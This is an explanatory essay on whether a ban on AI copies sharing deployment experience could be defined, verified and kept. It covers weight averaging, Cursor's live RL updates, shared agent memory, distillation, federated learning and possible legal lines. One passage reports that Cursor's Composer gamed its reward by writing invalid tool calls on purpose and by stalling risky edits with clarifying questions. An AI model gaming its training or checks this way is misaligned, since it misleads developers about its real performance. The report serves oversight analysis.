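# Can a ban on AI copies learning from each other's experience be defined, verified and kept?

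## What is cross-copy learning, and why would anyone prohibit it?

Cross-copy learning, or pooling, is any process by which the experience of one running copy of an AI model changes how other copies behave. Companies that offer AI models run many copies at once, each with its own conversation or task. If one copy works out how to get an awkward tax form accepted, the company may be able to give that method to every other copy by the next morning. People can share what they learn only by talking, writing and demonstrating, which is slower and loses a lot of information. Some people who want AI to stay near human limits therefore think pooling would let it exceed them, and see a ban as a way to prevent that. No known law or treaty contains such a ban, so it is hypothetical for now. Whether anyone could define, verify and keep one depends first on what passes between copies.

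### Copies, weights and memory

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to text. A checkpoint is a version of the weights saved at a particular moment. A company can load one checkpoint onto thousands of machines, and each running instance is a copy. The copies share the same weights and differ only in their context. A copy's context consists of the user's requests, any documents, its own earlier answers and the results of its actions.

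A copy's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it works, and whatever it learns during a session, which can be a lot, is held in its context. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes and disputes some examples from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel drafted an essay with a model passage by passage, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them himself and showed it the result. It then began to make good suggestions, but it lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. In another example, a coding assistant undid a hard-won optimisation after a summary replaced the full conversation, because the summary left out the reason for the optimisation.

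A developer can keep such lessons in two ways. It can leave the weights alone and save text or other data in a memory store, which copies read in later sessions. Or it can train the model further on records of the work, which changes the weights. Learning after deployment by either route is called continual learning. Patel doubted that notes could replace practice, and compared them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt and sending her away at the first mistake. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. The blogger was less sure that this must fail, because a model can read extremely long notes and build itself tools, and the teacher can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as he likes. If notes are enough, copies can pool what they learn without any change to their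 weights, and a ban that covers only changes to weights would not prevent it.

A copy's deployment experience is everything that happens while it works for users, including their requests, its own actions, the results and any feedback. In solitary learning, that experience changes only the copy that had it, much as a person's working life changes that person. Pooling passes the experience on to other copies. Patel's saxophone class is a pooled arrangement because each student benefits from earlier students' failures, though only to the extent that the teacher managed to write them down.

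### Why digital copies can share so much

The best-known argument that machines have an advantage here comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the founders of modern neural-network research. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he observes that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise fabrication, but can run exactly the same model on physically different machines. He contrasts them with a low-power analog computer that would learn by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits. Its knowledge would be useful only on those circuits and would be lost with them. A newer machine could acquire that knowledge only by mimicking the older one's outputs, a process he calls "slow and painful".

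Brains have the same limitation as the analog machine. No two are wired alike, so a surgeon cannot pass on her skill by copying her synapses into an apprentice's brain. She can demonstrate, explain and correct, and after some years the apprentice has roughly the same skill, stored in different wiring.

Identical digital copies have a shortcut. Suppose N copies start with the same weights, w, and each studies different data. Copy number 1 works out a change to its weights, Δ₁, that would improve its answers on its own data; copy number 2 works out Δ₂, and so on. Because the copies started out identical, a number at a given place in one list does the same job as the number at that place in every other list, and it makes sense to average the changes place by place:

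new weights = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Every copy then loads the new weights. They are all identical again, and each now reflects data that it never saw.

For one small training step, averaging the copies' changes has the same effect as training a single copy on all their data. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error, and the average of the gradients on N datasets is the gradient of the average error on all of them. The equivalence weakens if the copies work apart for a long time, because their changes grow large and may conflict. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in ten thousand met an unusual fault, its change enters the average at one ten-thousandth of its size. Developers can avoid this dilution by collecting records of what the copies did and training the model on the instructive ones. This also pools the copies'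 experience, although it involves no averaging between working copies.

Hinton thinks averaging is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and he concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. He fears that such systems may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that people probably could not stop one that wanted control. In his abstract, he proposes research on how to ensure that they never want it, but he does not propose stopping the sharing. In his examples, the sharing happens before release, when many processors divide up the training data. But the arithmetic would also work after release. If copies could compute useful changes from their work with users, the same averaging would merge those too.

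### Patel's suggestion and Sutskever's answer

That possibility came up in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel's interview with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had been arguing that people misdescribe the field's goal. A human has a foundation of skills, he said, but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. A superintelligence might likewise leave the laboratory like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old, then go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

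Patel saw two ways this might lead to runaway gains in capability. The learning algorithm could become so good at machine-learning research that it improved itself. Even if it didn't, copies spread through the economy could each learn a different job, and one model could end up doing all the jobs by "amalgamating their learnings". He suggested that such a model would be functionally superintelligent without any self-improving software, and that humans cannot merge their minds in the same way. He had made the same point in the earlier essay about continual learning. He asked whether Sutskever expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion.

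Sutskever answered in terms of the economy. He thought rapid growth likely and very rapid growth possible for some time, but he would not say how rapid. He called it "hard to predict" because workers would be very efficient, but the world is very big, many things in it move at their own speed, and countries would have different rules. He neither accepted nor rejected the claim that merged learning would amount to superintelligence, so that claim is Patel's. A little later Patel returned to the idea of a learner as good as a human that can also merge its brains, and called the situation precarious. Sutskever replied that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it is, and that the whole problem is the power of such systems.

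Patel's suggestion requires that copies can learn on the job roughly as people do, and that merging them preserves what each has learned. Hinton's argument establishes neither. In the earlier essay, Patel treated on-the-job learning as unsolved and gave even odds of its arriving by 2032. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom thezvi quotes in reply, gave even odds of its arriving by the end of 2028. He also described a less elegant route from the scenario *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote. In it, the developer trains the model further every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the copies' real work. Pooled learning would then emerge gradually from ordinary updates, with no single start date.

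### Forty working years a day

Cross-copy learning worries people because copies that share experience can accumulate it much faster than one copy can alone. If 10,000 copies each work 8 hours a day, together they gather 80,000 hours of experience daily. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is 40 working years, roughly one person's career, every day. Working around the clock, the copies would gather 120 working years a day, and the total grows in proportion to the number of copies.

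An hour of experience, however, can produce very different amounts of skill. In the interview Sutskever imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that models are a more extreme version of the first student, because they have practised everything and generalise from it much worse than people do. A fleet of 10,000 copies would complete the first student's 10,000 hours in a single hour, but it might also generalise poorly from them.

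The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, traced the weakness to self-verification (the ability to tell reliably whether a piece of work went well) and sample efficiency (how much a learner gets out of each attempt). He thought models were behind people on both, but that the difference was one of degree and was shrinking. If he was right, models are gaining more skill per hour with each generation, and an estimate made from one generation would be out of date for the next.

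Two other factors reduce how much copies learn from shared experience, however clever the learner is. The first is that their experience overlaps. If a thousand copies spend Monday on the same kind of invoice, the thousandth adds little to what the first few found out. The second is that some results take time. It may take months to find out whether a sales strategy or a course of treatment worked, and extra copies don't shorten the wait. They can try more strategies in parallel, which is very valuable, but forty working years of experience gathered in one day will include no project that lasted a month. The forty-year figure measures how much experience goes into the learning, and nobody can tell from it how much is learned.

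Even when heavily discounted, the copies' combined experience is broader than any person's. If only one hour in a hundred taught anything new, the 10,000 copies would still gather 800 useful hours a day, spread over every trade in which they work.

### What pooling does to a human bound

The reason someone might want to forbid cross-copy learning is clearest in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the London company Conjecture. The plan was to stop building models that are as powerful and general as possible and instead build "predictably boundable systems" that reason in human-like ways and stay within a human-like range of ability. Conjecture wanted systems that are good at chess for the same reasons humans are. Its test was whether one could replace the humans in any scheme with these systems without breaking the scheme or drastically changing how it behaves.

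The company chose the human range because it was familiar, not because it considered people inherently safe. Laws and institutions are implicitly designed for beings with roughly human abilities, and societies have long practice in making workable arrangements among such beings. Those arrangements would not restrain a system outside that range. Later that year, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) added design rules: libraries of human-level modules in place of one ever-larger model, no autonomous agents or swarms, and a human in the loop. Neither text has a rule about copies that learn from each other.

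The gap matters because pooling can defeat the purpose of a limit that every copy obeys. Suppose a regulator tests copies one at a time and finds that each starts work no better at its job than a capable professional, and learns from its own work no faster than a professional would. Ten thousand such copies then work for a year in ten thousand different posts. If each learns alone, it ends the year with one year's experience of one post, and the swap test still holds, because replacing it with a person who has spent a year in that post would change little. If the copies pool what they learn, each ends the year with some part of ten thousand working years of experience, drawn from every post. No human could then be swapped in for any of them, even though no copy worked longer hours than a person or learned faster from its own work than the regulator allowed.

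A regulator who wants to keep the bound could either test ability again after every merger or forbid mergers, which is what the ban does. Forbidding them looks attractive because ability is hard to measure. Conjecture itself complained that users of GPT-3 were still discovering what it could do long after its release.

The comparison with people is also a reason against a strict ban. Professionals learn from their colleagues, so a copy that could not read another copy's handover note would be more isolated than a human employee and would fail the swap test. But people cannot directly transfer everything they have learned to everyone at once. A ban that aims at human likeness would therefore have to allow some teaching between copies and forbid the rest. It is not obvious where to draw the line, since copies can write and read notes far faster than people can.

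Cognitive emulation has not become a working standard for drawing that line. By December 2024 Conjecture had recast its approach. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argued that developers should treat AI as software, to be understood, tested and maintained, and complained that the field gains new capabilities without understanding them. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, as its US director. Leahy, the best-known advocate of keeping AI within human limits, now pursues that goal more through politics than through engineering.

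### Has the limit already gone?

A sceptic can object that a ban comes too late, because models pool the experience of millions of people before anyone uses them. Sutskever described the text used in the first and largest stage of training as the whole world as people have projected it onto text, and Hinton says chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person could. A model trained on the case reports of every medical specialty already has no human equivalent. If a ban is meant to keep each copy within the range of one human life, training exceeded that limit long before anyone thought of pooling what copies learn at work.

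The objection seems right about breadth of knowledge, so defenders of a ban have to argue from the kind of learning and its rate. Text records what people thought worth writing down, but much of the skill in a job lies in adjustments they make without writing them down, as with the saxophone. In Patel's interview, Sutskever remarked that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes that models make. Pooled practice might supply some of that depth. As for the rate, Sutskever also called the stock of training text clearly finite. Deployment produces new experience every working day, and the amount grows with the number of customers.

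The strength of this reply depends on whether a lack of on-the-job learning is what holds models back. Patel believed it was, and thought human workers were valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context and learn from their failures. But thezvi thought models with no continual learning would still transform the economy, because people would build around what the models can do. Greenblatt thought that for most useful tasks, including software engineering, the models of the time had other weaknesses that mattered more. If thezvi and Greenblatt are right, developers could take models well past human ability while every copy learned alone, and a ban on pooling what copies learn would slow progress only in work that can't be learned from books.

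## How does experience pass between copies today?

Companies already pass deployment experience from copy to copy, mostly in tools for programmers, where the results of work are easy to record. Most directly, a developer trains the shared weights on customers' reactions and replaces every copy within hours. Companies also give copies something to read, without changing the weights. Some experience also reaches other copies through people and published documents, although nobody set up these routes for that purpose.

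### Weight updates from live use

The clearest public account of the direct route came in March 2026 from Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trained its own coding model, Composer, on the model's work for customers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

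Developers usually train coding models this way in simulated projects. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but it is much harder to simulate the programmer who gives the instructions and decides whether the result is any good. Cursor had plenty of real programmers, so it used them. One cycle went like this:

1. Cursor put a checkpoint into service. Software on the customers' side turned their reactions to its work into signals.
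2. The company collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions and condensed them into rewards.
3. It calculated how to adjust all the weights in light of the rewards, and applied the changes.
4. It ran the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing had become significantly worse.
5. If the results were good, it deployed the checkpoint, and the next cycle began.

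A cycle took about five hours, so customers could get several new versions of Composer in a day. The short cycle also helped training, because feedback is most useful when it concerns the model being trained. After a few days of updates, customers' earlier reactions would be to a version that had since been replaced.

One customer's reaction had very little influence. Jackson and colleagues found the feedback noisy and needed large batches to make progress, and large batches dilute rare lessons just as averaging does. The feedback slightly changed the model's behaviour for everyone who used it. Nobody could read the change itself, because it consisted of new values for the weights, but engineers could read the interactions behind it and test the resulting behaviour.

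Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, in which some users get one version and others get another. With the newer version of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase more often (+2.28%), users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%), and responses came faster (latency −10.3%). The gains are modest, and Cursor published neither the underlying rates nor the number of cycles behind them. They are still good evidence that some customers' reactions changed what other customers got.

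Bad habits spread by the same route. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a request in an exact format, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to write invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In a subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Composer would have made far fewer edits if the team hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score.

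Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its feature for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions people accepted or rejected. Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would narrow the group that shares each update.

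The loop ran in March, but it is unclear whether it still runs. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), and by December it had renamed the product Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor now trains its largest models jointly with SpaceX's AI division. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a long run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, and does not mention five-hour updates.

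### Shared memory

A memory store lets copies share experience without any training. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added memory to Managed Agents, a service that lets businesses run Claude as an agent that works through a task by itself with files and other tools. Without a store, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents that an agent sees as a folder of files and can read and edit with ordinary file commands. A store holds up to 10,000 memories, and a developer can attach up to eight stores to a session. When several sessions share a store, Anthropic keeps it in sync, so one agent can read what another wrote moments earlier.

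Which copies receive a lesson depends on how the customer arranges the stores. Each store belongs to one workspace, an area of the platform that a customer controls, so a law firm's notes do not reach a retailer's agents. Within it, the developer can create a separate store for each end user, which comes close to solitary learning, or attach one store to every session, which is pooling. The two arrangements differ by a few lines of configuration. A developer can also make a store read-only for most sessions, so they learn from it without adding to it.

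The memories are plain text that people can read, and every change an agent makes creates a separate saved version that records the session that made it. Anthropic keeps old versions for 30 days, but keeps recent versions of memories still in use for longer. A customer can export the history, restore an earlier text, or remove sensitive content from an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when.

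Stores fill up with duplicates and contradictions as agents write to them. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a process called dreaming to clean them up. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer submits one store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds lessons from the transcripts. This takes minutes to a few hours and produces a new store, leaving the old one unchanged. The developer can read the new store, then attach it to future sessions or discard it.

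This review is optional, because customers can also let dreaming update memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The company advertises that dreaming finds patterns "a single agent can't see on its own", such as recurring mistakes and methods that several agents have converged on. Dreaming is therefore a clear case of cross-copy learning, although it doesn't change the model's weights. It was still a research preview in November 2026.

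Anthropic reports that Harvey, a legal AI company, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests of dreaming, when its agents remembered things like workarounds for awkward file types. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have started at about 17% or less, so the tests presumably concentrated on tasks where they often failed. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, at 27% lower cost. Anthropic was promoting a product in both cases and gave no details of the tests. The figures also don't separate what agents gained from each other's notes from what they gained by rereading their own.

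GitHub, the largest host of software projects, has published better-controlled figures for a narrower kind of memory, used by its Copilot agents to write and review code. In GitHub's (2026) example, an agent reviewing a change notices that a version number has to match in three files, and stores this fact with the exact location of each line. The next agent to work on one of those files gets the note, checks the cited lines, and updates the other two files. If the code contradicts the note, the agent can store a corrected one. GitHub planted false notes to test this check, and reports that the agents consistently caught them.

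In an A/B test, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. For the agent that reviews code, 77% of feedback was positive with memory and 75% without. The notes stay within one repository. They can come only from the work of people with permission to change the repository, and only people with permission to read it can use them. GitHub (2026) set notes to expire after 28 days, but an agent that finds a note useful is encouraged to store it again, so a good note can last much longer. In March 2026, the company turned memory on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Repository owners can read and delete the stored notes.

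Copies can also share experience during a job. In Anthropic's service, a lead agent can split up an investigation and have other agents search error logs, support tickets and the history of recent releases. These agents work in parallel on shared files, and the lead agent can check back with each of them. If one finds the cause of a fault, the rest can stop looking for it within minutes. One copy's experience has then changed what the others do, though few people would call this a model learning from deployment.

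### Notes turned into weights

Copies have to find and reread their notes for every task, which takes time and computing power. In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train the lessons from these notes into a model's weights and then stop using the notes. Most of their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights.

The system starts with a store of past attempts, each labelled with the skill, outcome and source. When the small model is bad at a skill, a stronger model does the task, and the system adds the stronger model's successful attempts to the store. A skill qualifies for training if the small model has become good enough at it, or if the store holds at least two successful demonstrations by the stronger model. Training produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the effect of the original weights without changing them.

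Yang and colleagues did not assume that training had worked. For each skill they held back some examples and compared two scores on them: A_W, for the trained model without notes, and A_M, for the original model with notes. The notes for a skill went out of use only if both of these conditions held:

A_W − A_M ≥ δ and A_W > α

Here δ is the required margin, which may be slightly negative, and α is a minimum score. The second condition matters because a trained model could score higher than the original did with notes and still perform poorly. If a skill failed the test, its notes stayed available.

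In one example, the stronger model bought a kelly-green hoodie in size 3x-large for less than $60 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The record of that purchase became training data. Later, the system had to find a navy-blue hoodie in the same size and price range. The original model wrote the search query with the help of notes, because the trained model had not picked up that skill. The trained model did the other four steps without notes.

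Across six benchmarks, the full system scored 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the same model with notes and no training. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate was 82.1% with notes alone, 85.1% with training but no notes at the time of use, and 90.3% with the full system. Training evidently stored some lessons well in the weights, while others still worked better as text.

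In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tested how removing notes affected one trained model's answers. They used 600 notes for HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and scored answers by their overlap with the correct ones. With all the notes available, the model scored 71.1. Removing the 331 notes that their test had cleared lowered the score only to 70.9. Removing 331 notes at random lowered it to 67.6, and removing nearly all the notes straight after training lowered it to 66.8.

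These are laboratory results, with no customers involved. Of the 600 notes, 584 came from official training targets, so records of real work might give worse results. But the method requires nothing unusual, and any copy that loads the adapter gets the lessons. Yang and colleagues also warn that withdrawing notes from use does not erase what the weights have absorbed from them. An inspector of their system could find the memory store empty even though the model had already learned everything it once held.

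### Retraining, distillation and federated learning

Most experience that reaches the weights gets there more slowly, through periodic retraining on saved records of use. Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it trained the model with SpaceX's AI division on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. Everyone who uses Grok 4.5 thus benefits from the work of earlier customers and models. Chatbot companies can also train on conversations, as far as their data terms permit, and several have been changing those terms.

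Retraining can also be frequent. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and some contain fixes for specific complaints from developers. Each candidate first has to pass automatic tests. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use it in their own work, and the most promising candidates go to a small percentage of users in an A/B test.

People can read the saved records before training, but with trillions of tokens they can only read a sample. Cursor discovered that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company said the exact impact was unclear and removed the data for future models. If a developer with full access to its own data can make this mistake, a rule about what may enter training will be hard to follow even in good faith.

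Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer asks the first model, the teacher, to do many tasks, records its answers, and adjusts the second model until it tends to answer in the same way. In a simple case from ENGRAM, training makes the weaker model more likely to take the stronger model's action at each step of a demonstration. Hinton called this mimicry slow and painful, but unlike averaging, it doesn't require the two models to have the same size or design.

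Distillation can carry deployment experience to a developer that never had records of it. Suppose a company updates its model on a million customer conversations, and another company then trains its own model on the first model's answers. The second model may pick up some of what those customers taught the first. Even someone who reads all of those answers will rarely be able to tell which ones depended on the conversations. Anyone with access to a model can collect its answers, so experience may pass between companies and countries this way.

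Federated learning works the other way round: data stays where it is, and changes to the weights travel. A server sends the current weights to many devices, such as phones. Each phone trains briefly on its own data and returns only the change. The server combines these changes and sends out new weights. In the most common version, a device with more examples has more influence:

new weights = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

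Here n₁ is the number of examples on the first phone, and w and Δ₁ mean the same as in simple averaging. Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their changes to one weight are +0.02, +0.01 and −0.01. The combined change is (2 + 3 − 6) / 1,000, or −0.001. Two of the three phones had positive changes, but the weight falls slightly because the third phone had more data.

Phone keyboards are the standard use of federated learning. A keyboard can learn a new slang word from thousands of people while their messages stay on their phones. This is a clear improvement for privacy, but it makes no difference to a ban on pooling, since each phone's experience still changes the behaviour of all the others. An inspector also has less to look at, because the company has only long lists of numbers to show, not conversations. Some systems encrypt each phone's changes to the model so that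 even the server can read only their sum. Federated learning suits the largest models less well, as they do not fit on a phone and the companies that run them already have the conversations on their own servers.

### Prompts and skill files

A developer can also pass on a lesson by writing it down. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a copy reads before the user's first message. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in a particular form, and a copy opens it when that task comes up. If an engineer notices that copies keep making the same mistake, adding one sentence to either text can correct all of them as soon as the new version is in place.

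Sharing written prompts and skills is the oldest and most ordinary form of pooling, and a person often decides what is worth passing on. Memory products are beginning to replace that person. Anthropic reports that agents at Netflix now carry corrections from one session to the next, where people used to update prompts and skills by hand. The two methods may produce identical text, but they differ in who writes it and how many lessons they can pass on in a day.

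Anyone with access to prompts and skill files can easily read them. Many companies keep theirs private, but xAI has a public repository with prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the Grok bot on X. The repository shows outsiders what instructions the copies receive, but not always why an instruction was added. For example, an instruction about tax forms could come from a thousand failed sessions or from an employee who knows about tax.

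### People and the public web

Some transfers need no dedicated system. A programmer learns a trick from one copy and explains it to another copy the next day. A copy repairs a program, its user saves the repair, and every copy that later works on the program can read it. GitHub's memory speeds up this kind of transfer. One copy picks up a convention from an experienced developer's change and stores it, and another copy points it out when a newer colleague forgets it.

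Experience can also pass through the web between copies used by strangers. Someone asks a chatbot why a printer isn't working and posts the helpful answer in a forum. Another company's chatbot may find the post in a search that afternoon. If a developer later collects the forum for training data, the answer can also end up in the weights of a new model. Each step is public and readable, but the post may not mention a chatbot, and nobody involved intended to pool experience. Little experience passes this way, because people post only a small part of what copies do for them. This is also the only route that a company could not shut down by changing its own software.

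### The routes compared

The table lists each route's speed, reach and legibility (how much of the transfer a person could read). The speeds are rough estimates where no company has published a figure.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from live use | About five hours at Cursor | Everyone who uses the new checkpoint | Interactions readable; changes to weights not |
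| Shared files during a job | Seconds to minutes | Copies working on the same job | Readable |
| Memory stores | As soon as another copy reads the note | Sessions in one workspace, or users of one repository | Readable, often with a history of changes |
| Dreaming | Minutes to a few hours, plus any review | Sessions to which the customer attaches the new store | Readable before use |
| Notes turned into weights | One round of training and testing | Any copy that loads the adapter | Notes readable; adapter not |
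| Periodic retraining | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the new model | Records readable, but too many to check; weights not |
| Distillation | Days to months | Any model trained on the answers, including a competitor's | Answers readable; the experience behind them hidden |
| Federated learning | Hours to days per round | Every device that loads the new weights | Data stays on the device; changes to weights not readable |
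| Prompts and skill files | Minutes, once someone has written the text | Every copy that receives the file | Readable, but often private |
| People and the public web | Minutes to years | Potentially any model from any developer | Readable, but hard to trace to a copy |

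## Can a written rule separate ordinary retraining from forbidden pooling?

If an engineer reads a complaint about one copy and repairs the fault in all of them, that is pooling in the literal sense, but few supporters of a ban would want to stop her. A usable rule has to forbid some transfers of experience and allow others, and there are at least six places to draw the line. The numbers below are arbitrary, but a rule needs some number before anyone can apply it.

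- Medium: deployment experience may not change the weights, though copies may share text.
- Reach: experience may pass between copies that work for one tenant (a customer whose data and copies the provider keeps separate from those of other customers), but no further.
- Speed: one copy's experience may not affect another copy for 30 days.
- Human selection: a person has to read and approve each lesson before other copies get it.
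- Purpose: a developer may use deployment experience to repair faults or to suit a user's tastes, but not to make copies more capable.
- Effect on ability: no update that draws on deployment experience may raise the model's score on a set of work tests by more than five percentage points.

The table applies these rules to six cases: a company trains a new model every year on the chats of consenting users; a company updates a model's weights every five hours, as Cursor did; a firm's agents write notes that its other agents read; a chatbot remembers one user's earlier conversations; an engineer fixes a bug after a customer complains; and a developer distils a new model from the logs of its predecessor's work. The last row gives the answers that would keep copies within human range, judged by whether a person who had done the copy's job could still take its place (Conjecture's swap test).

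| Line | Yearly model from users' chats | Five-hourly update | One firm's shared notes | One user's memory | Bug fix after a complaint | Successor from predecessor's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows a new prompt, forbids retraining | Forbids |
| Reach | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| Speed | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids for 30 days | Allows |
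| Human selection | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, unless staff approve each note | Forbids, unless the user approves each note | Allows | Forbids |
| Purpose | Depends on the stated aim | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Depends on the stated aim |
| Effect on ability | Forbids a large gain | Allows, if each gain is small | Forbids a large gain | Forbids a large gain | Usually allows | Forbids a large gain |
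| Needed for a human bound | Forbid | Forbid | Depends on the number of copies | Allow | Allow | Forbid |

None of the six rules reproduces the last row. Medium and reach come closest, but they get shared notes and bug fixes wrong. The yearly model is the most awkward case because it is about as ordinary as retraining gets, yet it gives every copy something from millions of other copies' conversations. The users' consent doesn't resolve this, because it settles only whether the company may use the chats, and a human bound depends on what the copies learn from them.

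### Where each line goes wrong

A rule that permits learning in text but not in weights is attractive because text is easier to correct. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains, a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. However, copies can also learn a great deal from each other through text, as Harvey's agents apparently did from their notes. The rule would also forbid some learning that is never shared. For example, a company could not train an adapter on a novelist's drafts for her alone, even though no other copy would ever load it. Some memories are neither text nor weights, because a system can also store activations, the numbers that a model computes as it reads, and load them again later. *How might continual learning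 affect safety and alignment?* treats the difference between readable and unreadable memory as one of degree, so whoever drafts the rule would have to decide whether to permit stored activations.

Reach is an easier test to apply, since providers already keep their tenants apart. But a tenant can be a dentist with one assistant or a bank with 10,000 agents, and the bank's agents could pool forty working years of experience a day without breaking the rule. The provider is presumably a tenant too, so it could pool everything its own copies learn while doing its research, where a runaway gain in ability would matter most. Yet the rule forbids the provider from fixing a bug for all its customers if it learned of the bug from one of them.

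A waiting period limits pooling less than it seems to. Under a 30-day rule, copies still gather experience as fast as before, and after the first month their lessons reach other copies at the same rate, only a month late. A model trained once a year on the work of 10,000 copies gets about 14,600 working years of experience at once. A long interval does slow compounding, in which better copies gather better experience for the next round. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year, while a yearly cycle allows one. That is an advantage, but a strict waiting period also delays security repairs and stops a chatbot from remembering yesterday's conversation.

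Human selection comes closest to how people teach each other, and it restores the bottleneck that pooling removes. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each lesson can approve 240 in an eight-hour day, however many copies are at work. The difficulty is defining a lesson. The bottleneck disappears if a reviewer can approve a 300-page manual or a whole training set at once, but if every lesson must be one short note, a user has to approve each thing her own assistant remembers about her.

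A company can redescribe the purpose of an update more easily than any other feature of it. When Cursor's engineers stopped Composer from dodging penalties with invalid tool calls, they repaired a fault and also used experience from live work to improve the model. Jackson and colleagues write that every attempt to cheat the reward becomes in effect "a bug report" for improving the training system. A company that thinks of training this way could honestly describe most of its updates as repairs. It could also say, often truthfully, that it distils a successor to save money.

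A limit on ability targets the right thing, but a developer can get around it with many small updates. Cursor's cycle allows 144 updates in 30 days. If each raised the score by a tenth of a point, the model would gain 14.4 points in a month without any single update coming near five points. A regulator can prevent this by measuring from a fixed starting version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests something similar called drift bounds, which require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and to be evaluated again if it drifts too far. But the score would also rise if the developer trained the model on new textbooks, so a regulator who objects only to pooling would have to find out how much of the gain came from other copies' experience.

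### What counts as one copy?

If each conversation counts as a separate copy, a chatbot that remembers on Tuesday what its user said on Monday has passed experience from one copy to another. A ban that counted copies this way would also forbid solitary learning, except within a single conversation.

Philosophers face the same difficulty in deciding which part of a language model, if any, might be a mind. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review several candidates. One is the model itself, but it behaves very differently in different conversations. Another is the hardware, but successive messages in a conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, or one of two views that also take account of the persona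 the model adopts, but they accept that there may be no single right answer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a thread of conversational memory, which can continue if the provider switches to another model partway through.

A legislature can define what counts as one copy. The natural definition is an agent together with its memory, so that all sessions that read and write the same store count as one copy. One user's assistant is then a single copy, however many conversations it has. But 10,000 agents that share a store would also be a single copy, so the ban would not stop them from learning from each other's experience.

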